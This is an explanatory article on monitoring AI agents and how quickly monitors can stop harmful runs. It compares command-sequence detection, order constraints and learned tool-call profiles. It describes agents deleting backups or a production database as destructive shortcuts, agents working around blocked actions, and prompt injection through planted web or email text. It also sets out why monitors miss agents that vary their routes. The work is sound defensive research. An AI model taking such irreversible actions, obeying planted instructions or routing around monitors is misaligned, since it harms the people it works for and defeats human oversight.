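# Interrupting AI agents that improvise: command-order monitoring compared with monitoring of goals and tool use

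## What does it take to stop an AI agent in time?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes its task. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and move data, often in long sessions that nobody watches. An agent can do damage during this work by misreading the task, following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or taking a destructive shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. Monitoring means having software or people check what an agent does so that someone can step in.

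Much security software uses command-order monitoring, which compares the activity on a machine with sequences of actions that past intruders used or that a healthy program normally produces. The alternative is to judge each tool request in context, or to infer what the agent is working toward and compare that with its task. The choice matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because agents improvise. When one approach fails, an agent uses the error message to choose another, so the order of its commands changes from run to run.

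With any monitoring method, the alert has to come early enough to be useful. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

### One turn of the loop

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that reasons, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that connects the two. The framework and the loop make up the harness, the software around the model.

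*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one turn runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message with no further call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

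Suppose a company asks an agent to back up its customer database to a spare disk. Five seconds in, the agent uses the shell (the tool that runs typed commands) to export the database, but the export fails because the disk is full. The agent lists the disk's contents and finds that a folder with last month's thirty backups takes up most of the space. At 25 seconds, it writes in its reasoning text that clearing old backups would make room. At 30 seconds, it deletes the folder through the shell. It repeats the export, which now works, and at 100 seconds it reports that the backup is complete.

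Each step makes sense given the previous result. But the company now has one backup instead of thirty, and if an error got into the live database last week, no good copy is left.

### What each record contains

The full record of such a run, with its calls, their results and any reasoning, is its trajectory. Few observers have all of it.

The computer that runs the commands keeps records, called telemetry, of processes, files, logins and connections. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company guards its own coding agents and notes that security logs of this kind mostly show what happened. In the backup example, they record that a shell process deleted thirty files, but not the request for a backup. An administrator tidying up would leave much the same trace.

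The harness's log records the user's request, each tool call, any approval and each result. OpenAI's security team uses this log to investigate alerts from the machine where Codex is running. When software on the machine raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the log to find out what the user asked for and what Codex did, then passes its analysis to people. But the harness's log is incomplete too. Zheng and colleagues describe an event in which the harness records a successful "execute script" call and the host records a shell process writing to a file. Both records look harmless, and neither shows that a planted instruction has changed the task. Anything the script then starts may also bypass the harness.

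The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast its run. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs an hourly job in the computer's scheduler. An hour later, after the run has ended, the scheduler starts a shell that connects to an attacker's machine. Stopping the agent at that point would not prevent the connection. The harness's log records the installation but not the connection, which appears in host telemetry without the conversation that led to it.

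A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. In the backup example, only the chain of thought mentions deletion before the delete call exists, and it does so five seconds earlier. According to Bolin, the Codex harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a company that uses the agent has less text to monitor than the company that runs the model.

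The agent's output, meaning its closing message and any files it has changed, comes last. The message "Backup complete" is true, but it arrives 70 seconds after the deletion, too late to prevent it.

### Alerts, blocks and interruptions

A blocking monitor must approve an action before it runs. An after-the-fact monitor reads the record of the action, perhaps a second or a day later. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use after-the-fact monitoring on their own agents, with a second model reviewing transcripts and people examining the ones it flags. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion. This is soon enough to find out what an agent did but far too late to protect the thirty backups.

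An alert does not stop an agent by itself. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then either halts execution or escalates to a human. Escalation can take hours longer than an automatic halt.

Blocking an action is also different from ending a run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a blocking monitor for Codex. Most of the agent's actions run inside a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, and a separate agent must approve any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of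 those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

So more than half of the blocks did not stop the agent, which is what the designers wanted, because most blocked agents still have legitimate work to do. But this design is weak against an agent set on a harmful route, because the agent receives the refusal as another result and can work around it. In the backup example, an agent whose delete command is blocked could overwrite the old files instead. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness for tool-using agents in which a denied call returns a message telling the model not to attempt the same thing by other means, but a model can fail to follow that instruction.

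Interruption means ending or pausing the run so that it takes no further action. The harness in *Agentao* lets a user or the host program cancel a whole turn, one tool call or a helper agent working in the background. Cancelling only one call would still leave the run going. Auto-review ends a trajectory after repeated denials.

### A race between three times

The test of reliable interruption used from here on is a home-made one, with three times in it. The monitor raises its alert at time D, counted from the start of the run. Stopping the run takes a further L, which covers the wait in a queue, any human decision and the command that ends the process. The harm occurs at H. The stop succeeds only if

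D + L < H

and reliability is the chance of that among harmful runs:

reliability = P(D + L < H, given a harmful run) = recall × P(D + L < H, given a harmful run that the monitor flags)

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. A missed run has no D, so reliability cannot exceed recall and may be much lower. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs but half of the resulting stops come too late, reliability is 45%.

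In the backup example, H is 30 seconds. If a monitor that reads the reasoning raises an alert at 27 seconds, three seconds remain for L. A harness that automatically ends the run within a second would stop the agent in time. An engineer who takes five minutes to answer the alert would be too late, although a test of recall would count both cases as successes. Recall measured on finished transcripts therefore doesn't measure whether an alert leaves enough time to stop the agent, and GovAI reasonably argues that companies should also report the time lag between an attack and its detection.

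A blocking monitor holds each action it reviews until it reaches a verdict, so an action that it correctly denies does no harm. This delays every reviewed action. If the run continues after a denial, the agent may try another harmful action, which the monitor would also have to stop in time.

H is sometimes too short for a human to respond. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. It did so in one call to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the founder's account.

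Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, with no undo. Railway later recovered the data, and now holds every such deletion for 48 hours before making it final. This moves H two days later without changing D or L, and may be the easiest improvement wherever an action can be delayed.

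H depends on the type of harm. The PocketOS founder reported a 30-hour outage. H for the outage had passed within seconds, but H for permanent data loss never came. A grace period doesn't help with a leak either, because nobody can recall data that a stranger has already copied. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

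### Why most alerts are false

Reliability has to be judged together with the share of harmless runs stopped, because a harness that stopped every run at the first step would score 100% on reliability. If every alert leads to a stop, the share of harmless runs stopped equals the monitor's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs it flags.

A false positive rate that sounds small can still swamp the true alerts. Take 100,000 runs of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%:

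| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 500 | 99,490 | 99,990 |
| All runs | 509 | 99,491 | 100,000 |

Nine alerts in 509 are true, or 1.8%. People tend to expect something nearer 90%, because they forget how rare harmful runs were to begin with. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this old point about probability to computer security. With b for the base rate (the share of runs that are harmful), r for recall and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

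share of alerts that are true = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the share of alerts that are true depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases that share only to 2.0%, while cutting f from 0.5% to 0.05% increases it to about 15%. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag at most about 9 in 100,000 harmless runs.

Axelsson considered a small office network with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alarms are true. Catching only 70% of intrusions lowers that share to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one per 1,000, with detection still perfect, lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms well before the share fell that low. The evidence came from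 studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because no one had run the experiment on security staff.

The figure of ten harmful runs in 100,000 is invented, and the worst cases may be much rarer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and gave none of the real ones its highest severity rating. That count excludes any cases the monitor missed, but it suggests how small b can be.

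The false alert rate also depends on what one counts. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem, and long agent runs make it worse. If the 0.5% applied to each tool call instead of each run, a harmless run of 200 calls would have a 63% chance of at least one false alert (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, assuming independent errors). Mistaking a rate per call for a rate per run can therefore put an estimate off by a factor of a hundred.

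False alerts also slow the response, because the usual remedy is to have a person check each alert before anything stops. At ten minutes each, 509 alerts take 85 hours to check, and the time they spend in the queue adds to L. Automatic stopping avoids the queue but halts 500 harmless runs to catch at most nine harmful ones. That could be well worth it if a halt is a brief pause, but not if it destroys a day's work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem for network alarms, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it analyses policies that use waiting times to decide on a response. Waiting for a second signal would spare many harmless runs, but the backup agent left only three seconds to act.

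## How does monitoring by command order work?

Command-order monitoring works best on programs that do nearly the same thing every time they run. A mail server accepts a message, checks the address and writes the message to disk, thousands of times a day. If it makes its usual requests in an unfamiliar order, something has probably gone wrong.

### Windows of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) learned the normal order from system calls. A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. The researchers recorded the calls of programs that run with full administrator rights, keeping the order but not the arguments. A complete record rarely repeats exactly, but they found that the order within a few consecutive calls stays very stable.

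Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, give a small example. Suppose a normal run makes seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap. (The mmap call maps a file into memory.) Sliding a window three calls wide along this run gives five windows. The first and last are identical, so the database of normal behaviour holds four. In a later run, the sixth call is mmap instead of read:

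| Window | Normal run | Later run | In the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | Yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, mmap | Yes |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, mmap, open | Yes |
| 4 | mmap, open, read | mmap, open, mmap | No |
| 5 | open, read, mmap | open, mmap, mmap | No |

One changed call produces two mismatches in five windows, or 40%. A percentage means little for a server that runs for months, so Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured how strange the strangest window is. With d(w, v) for the number of positions in which windows w and v differ, and k for the window length,

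anomaly score = (1/k) × max over new windows w of [ min over normal windows v of d(w, v) ]

Both unfamiliar windows differ from their nearest normal window in one position, so the score is 1/3.

For the main experiments, the researchers used windows of ten calls. They sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a widely used mail server, which made over 1.5 million system calls in response. All that activity contained only 1,318 distinct windows. They built similar databases for a printing program, lpr, and a file-transfer server, ftpd, and then ran known attacks:

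| Attack | What it does | Mismatched windows | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| syslogd | Overflows a buffer in sendmail and runs the attacker's code | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| sunsendmailcp | Makes sendmail append a message to a system file | 25% | 0.6 |
| decode | Changes a file through an old mail alias | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| lprcp | Overwrites a file through the printer queue | 9% | 0.5 |
| ftpd | Runs programs as administrator through a configuration mistake | 38% | 0.7 |

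All five produced mismatches, though decode produced as few as seven. Two failed break-ins and a mail-forwarding loop also produced mismatches. However, this test couldn't produce a false positive, because the researchers had put every normal variation they tried into the database.

To measure a realistic false positive rate, Hofmeyr and colleagues traced 2,766 real print jobs on 77 machines at MIT over two weeks. They built the database from a sample of 700 jobs and set the threshold just low enough to catch the lprcp attack. The remaining jobs produced about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the sample of normal jobs halved the rate. These figures are tentative because they come from one program and one attack. Some of the false positives came from real faults, including a job so large that the machine ran out of disk space. The printing program behaved correctly,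 but the error sent it down a rarely used path, much as a full disk did to the backup agent.

The researchers preferred missing an intrusion to raising a false alarm, because adding monitors reduces only the misses. Two independent monitors that each miss 30% of intrusions together miss 9%, but their false alarms add up.

The method works because system calls sit at fixed places in a program's code, so their short-range order changes little whatever the input. An attack that exploits a flaw tends to push the program into code it seldom runs, or to replace the code altogether. The method misses attacks that do neither. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, and also one who grabs a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it. The method also ignores the calls' arguments, so deleting thirty backups looks the same as deleting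 thirty temporary files.

The mismatches come in bursts, and in one syslogd attack they began near the start. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore thought a real-time monitor might catch some intrusions before the intruder gained access. In the terms used earlier, D could come well before H.

### Rules for the stages of an attack

The older alternative is to write down what a known attack looks like. Hofmeyr and colleagues describe systems in which experts encoded past intrusions as rules. They also describe USTAT, which represented an intrusion as a series of system states and tracked how far the current activity had progressed through the series.

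The lprcp attack shows how such a rule could work. Old versions of lpr had only 1,000 names for files in the printer queue, and they reused a name without removing the old file. The attacker queues a link to the victim's file, runs the counter through 1,000 jobs until the link's name is due for reuse, and prints a new file, which overwrites the victim's. A rule for this attack would move to its first stage when a suspicious link enters the queue and to its second as the counter climbs, and would raise an alert before the final print job. The rule still matches if other people's jobs come in between, so it is more reliable than searching for an exact sequence of commands.

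Stage rules suit scripts because a script performs the same steps in the same order each time. When Forrest and colleagues repeated their attacks, most gave identical or nearly identical results. Later experiments compared lpr at MIT with lpr at the University of New Mexico. The normal databases at the two sites differed considerably, but the lprcp attack left almost the same trace at both. It produced 17 distinct unfamiliar windows against the MIT database and 16 against the New Mexico one, and all 16 were among the 17.

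People who follow a playbook should be predictable for a similar reason. If a procedure has worked on previous companies, an intruder has little reason to change it for the next one, so a rule that describes its stages will keep matching. A match with a known attack is also stronger evidence of an intrusion than unfamiliar behavior is. Hofmeyr and colleagues suggested responding aggressively to known signatures and more cautiously to new anomalies, which would shorten L, the time needed to stop the run, for the attacks that people understand best. But someone must have seen the attack before to write the rule, and the rule covers only the sequence they described.

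### What a monitor can enforce from the run so far

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, however carefully someone writes them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has no access to the program's future steps or to other runs that might have happened. It can enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run on its own and meets two further conditions:

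- If the policy rejects a partial run, it also rejects every continuation of that run.
- If the policy rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of that run.

The first condition holds because a run may end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a bad beginning even if later steps might repair it. The second holds because the monitor has to act at some definite step. Policies that meet all these requirements are called safety properties, and they have the form "this must never happen".

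"The agent must never delete the last good backup" is a rule of this form. The deletion would happen at a particular step, so halting the agent just before that step prevents it.

A monitor can't enforce "The agent must eventually make a new backup" by halting the agent, because halting it doesn't produce a backup. If the policy rejects every partial run that has no new backup yet, the first condition fails, because the next step might make one. If the policy accepts such runs for the time being, the second condition fails, because the policy rejects an agent that runs forever without making a backup but never rejects any finite part of that run. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

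Adding a deadline doesn't always make a rule enforceable. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because the seconds keep passing. Schneider points out that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, since halting stops the count. The monitor needs control over whatever causes the violation, and it has none over an hourly job that an agent has already left in another program's scheduler.

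The result applies to monitors that can only halt the agent. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more. For example, a harness could make the backup itself.

### Fixed sequences and order constraints

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that no message may be sent after a file has been read. The monitor needs two states: it starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on it permits every step except a send, regardless of what has happened since the read or how much time has passed.

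An order constraint can catch routes that a rule based on a fixed sequence misses. For example, a rule that flags the sequence "read a secret, compress it, upload it" will miss an agent that pastes the secret into a source file and pushes the code to a public site. The order constraint "nothing leaves the network after a secret is read" covers both routes. Basin et al. (2012) include history-based access control, which allows or blocks an action based on what came before it, among the policies that a monitor can enforce in this way.

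An order constraint could also have saved the thirty backups. The rule "No old backup may disappear until a new one is complete" forbids the deletion at 30 seconds, whatever the agent tried first. It also forbids overwriting the files, provided that the rule's author counted overwriting as a way for a backup to disappear. Schneider similarly warns that a rule about sending messages has to cover every way to send one, including any buried deep in the system. The rule's author no longer has to foresee every sequence of steps the agent might take, but does have to list every way to perform one kind of action. This is easy for an agent with a few narrow tools, but may be very hard for an agent with a shell.

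Banning all sending after a read also blocks harmless work. For example, an agent that reads a password to log in to a service could not then contact the service. The ban is stricter than necessary, since the company only cares whether secret information gets out. But Schneider shows that no halting monitor can enforce exactly that, because whether information gets out depends on comparing a run with other possible runs.

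*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies order constraints to customer-service agents. Its system, Agent-C, checks each tool call before it runs. One rule allows the agent to look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. When a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another. Conformance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both models completed slightly more tasks within the rules. The 100% follows from the design and doesn't show whether the rules cover everything that could go wrong. Agent-C also accepts rules such as "a file that has been opened must be closed afterwards". If the model tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error, as we would expect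 from Schneider's result.

Rules that aren't tailored to one application do much worse. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general constraints, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action such as a deletion or a payment. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to hijack an agent. The constraints flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The recordings contain no approvals, so the constraints flagged every action they classified as risky.

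A constraint can be more precise if it uses the arguments of the calls. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, send money. In one, the agent pays a known supplier, and in the other it pays an attacker whose account number appears only in an email. A monitor that checks only tool names cannot distinguish these runs. Flagging only payments to people absent from earlier account data reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell clearly in a pooled set of 700 from many models.

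Attackers could exploit the new rule by planting a single line that looked like a directory entry. This made the attacker's account count as known in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. Trusting only the answers to lookups the agent had requested reduced this to zero for the attacks tested, with no loss of detection.

Kekatos and colleagues also report that the five general constraints triggered alerts before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. When the alert came earlier, the median lead was one tool call. A blocking monitor could act in both groups, but a monitor that checks each call after it has run would typically have one call's worth of time to act in the first group and none in the second.

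### Learning the normal order of tool calls

Researchers have also revived learned profiles, using tool calls in place of system calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from an agent's normal runs. It needs only the log of a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and records each call's input, output and position in the sequence of calls.

The main test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, gets a recommendation of departments that fit the patient's symptoms, and then collects a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may collect their checklists in either order. To allow for this, TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels. Tools that must follow one another go on successive levels, and tools that normal runs use in either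 order share a level. It then splits each run into short units, here "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".

Next, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee pain or arm pain for a visit to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if any unit is unfamiliar. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the run's details with the learned conditions, which can catch errors such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

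Liu and colleagues tested this agent and another that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar, malicious sequences, and half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong details. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of abnormal runs for the clinic and 93.3% for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 77.7% and 75.7%. In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong details.

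Splitting runs into units accounts for much of this. Without it, the clinic's F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and the share of alerts that are true) fell from 0.965 to 0.756. Parts of a run repeat far more reliably than the whole, which is also why short windows had helped with system calls.

Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate, but their other figures imply about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs with ten harmful ones, a rate of 3% would mean about 3,000 false alerts, far too many for automatic stopping. The rate might fall with more normal runs to learn from. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector of temporal attack patterns with a false positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data. It also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a company would have to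 prepare new ones for every new kind of agent.

In a more realistic trial at a technology company, testers tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. In some runs, testers planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before checking its findings. In others, they changed the code that the agent would execute. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies, or 94.3%.

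All three agents follow a set workflow. The clinic agent always starts with the keywords, the purchasing agent moves down a tree of company departments, and the vulnerability agent has some choice of sources within a fixed pattern. They are much more like sendmail than like an agent that changes its plan after each error. The levels depend on this regularity. If normal runs use two tools in both orders, TraceAegis puts them on the same level and stops checking which comes first. A coding agent may read, edit and test files in almost any order, so most of its tools would end up on one level, and TraceAegis could check little of their order.

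## Why does a fixed sequence miss an agent that changes its route?

A fixed sequence describes one route to a result, and an agent usually has many. Suppose an instruction hidden in a web page tells an agent to copy a company's customer list to an outside storage site. The agent has to find the file first and upload it last. In between, it has to compress the file and get a login for the site, in either order. Suppose also that the agent can use any of three tools for each step. For the upload, these might be a transfer program, a short Python script and a web browser.

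### Counting the routes

A choice of three tools at each of four steps gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and the two possible orders double that to 162. A rule that matches one exact sequence of tools covers one of the 162.

This count assumes that every tool works the first time. If one tool can fail at each step before the agent switches to another, each step can go nine ways: three in which the first tool works, and six in which one tool fails and another works. The total rises to 2 × 9⁴, or 13,122. A full disk or an expired password is enough to change the agent's route, even if the agent isn't evading anything.

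A defender can loosen the rule to cover more routes:

| What the rule matches | Routes covered, out of 162 | When it raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| One full sequence of tools | 1 | At the upload |
| The first two steps of one sequence | 9 | At the second step |
| Any listed tool for each of the first three steps, in either order | 162 | At the third step |
| Customer data leaving the network | 162 | At the upload |

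A rule that matches only two steps gives an earlier alert, but it would also flag a lot of harmless work, such as an agent finding a customer file and compressing it to archive old records.

Listing the tools for each step works like the stage rules described earlier. Nine entries cover all 162 routes because each tool needs only one entry, however many routes use it. But a fourth way to compress the file would create 54 new routes, and the rule would miss all of them until someone added a tenth entry.

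A rule against customer data leaving the network also covers upload methods that nobody anticipated, if the monitor can recognise the data after the agent has compressed it. But the alert comes only at the upload, so the monitor must be able to block the upload to prevent the harm. Order constraints have the same drawback when the forbidden step is itself the harm.

The number of possible routes doesn't measure how often an agent takes each one. If an agent took the same route 95 times in 100, a monitor looking for that one sequence would catch it nearly every time. So the case against fixed sequences depends on how much agents vary their routes in practice.

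### How far agents repeat themselves on short tasks

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each, producing 1,140 trajectories. The tasks included looking up a contact and sending an email, finding a free slot in a calendar, and adding up the value of an inventory. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

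To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that would turn one list of tool names into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

Suppose one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, while another skips the contact lookup. The two lists of calls differ by one edit and the longer one has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A separate measure, argument consistency, is the overlap between the arguments two runs supplied at the same step.

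Across all tasks and models, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69:

| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

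The runs vary far less than the figure of 162 might suggest. For most of these models, a monitor that stored two or three sequences per task would probably recognise most later runs. It would have to match tool names rather than the full text of each call, because the arguments vary more. This is a real drawback, since in the banking example only the arguments showed that the money was going to an attacker.

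Vague requests produced more variation. Four of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow," and many real requests are at least this vague. Sequence similarity was 0.79 on these tasks and 0.89 on the others, while argument consistency was 0.52 compared with 0.72.

Yagubyan also found that a model was more often correct when its runs on a task were similar. When similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Differences in arguments had no clear relation to success. Since 60% of first departures came within the first two calls, Yagubyan suggests comparing those two calls with a reference run and flagging any difference.

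This is easy to do, but it may not work on longer tasks. The easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two calls made up most of the run. Unusual sequences in this experiment were also a sign of botched tasks rather than harmful ones. If botched tasks are far more common than harmful ones, most alerts will be about mistakes.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found somewhat more variation with only three tools, which searched for documents, opened them and submitted an answer. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, averaging 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences per ten runs. (Yagubyan quotes 2.0 to 4.2, from an earlier version of the paper.) Questions that took more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across the four models.

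Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In a smaller test of 20 questions with five runs each, Mehta set the temperature to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro then repeated a single sequence every time, while Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 different sequences.

However, counting distinct sequences can exaggerate how much runs differ. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, object that an exact match treats two runs as different even if one merely contains an extra action. In their example, an agent in a simulated house has to put a salt shaker on a cabinet. Of ten successful runs, five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. All ten later reached the same second countertop and took identical actions from there.

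Ma and colleagues instead compare what an agent does each time it reaches the same situation. They tested how well this predicts whether an agent will succeed at a task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their measure averaged 0.81 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for counting distinct sequences. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps in runs of roughly 16 to 28 steps, the sequence count scored between 0.48 and 0.53, probably because nearly every run had a unique sequence, so the count gave no information about the task.

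Comparing situations would work better for a monitor than comparing whole sequences, because an agent could take an extra look around without raising an alert. But Ma and colleagues' method needs several runs of the same task and a definition of "the same situation" for each environment. A monitor on a company's network usually has only one run of a task that nobody has set before.

Order monitoring therefore remains useful for agents that do short, well-specified jobs with a few tools, such as processing refunds. These jobs have few normal orders, and a departure from them is informative. But the evidence comes from tests in which agents had few reasons to change route. Yagubyan also warns that simulated tools may overstate consistency, because real tools return varying results.

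### What changes on longer tasks

An agent has more chances to depart from an earlier route in a longer run. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that has followed the route so far has a 95% chance of repeating the next step. It would repeat a whole three-step route 86% of the time, a 20-step route 36% of the time and an 80-step route less than 2% of the time. Some models do average about 80 steps. When Mehta gave the same four models software bugs to fix, with free use of the command line, their average run ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro.

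In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs, of about 31 tool calls each, on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Two runs of the same model on the same bug typically produced different text within the first 1% of the run. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, because the hardware and software that run a model also introduce small variations.

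In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug. Their first commands differed even though nothing had failed and nobody had interfered. But different wording does not always lead to a different command, so the 1% figure does not measure how soon commands diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge more, but they did not test this.

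An agent's mix of actions varies less between runs of the same task than the order of those actions, a pattern that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call "what but not when" in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. Runs were less alike on GAIA, which involves open-ended web browsing and file handling, than on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation with a fixed set of tools. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem. If so, order monitoring will get harder as agents improve.

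*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports something similar for tasks of about 20 rounds of tool calls. Lee analyzed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools across 32 applications. On 58% of tasks, successful runs by different models used largely the same set of tools. Taking the order of tools into account made it harder to tell successful runs from failed ones, so Lee left order out of the main measure.

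Lee also found that when an agent called a tool that most successful runs had not used, the chance that its next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. After an error, agents retried the same tool about 47% of the time and otherwise did something else. Both responses disrupt a fixed sequence, because a retry adds a call and a switch replaces one.

In Lee's data, successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task used the expected tools about equally for the first half of the run, and a difference appeared only about three quarters of the way through. Lee estimates that restarting the worst third of runs at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. That may be worth doing when an agent is only failing at its task, but an agent could easily take a harmful action before a monitor could detect the difference.

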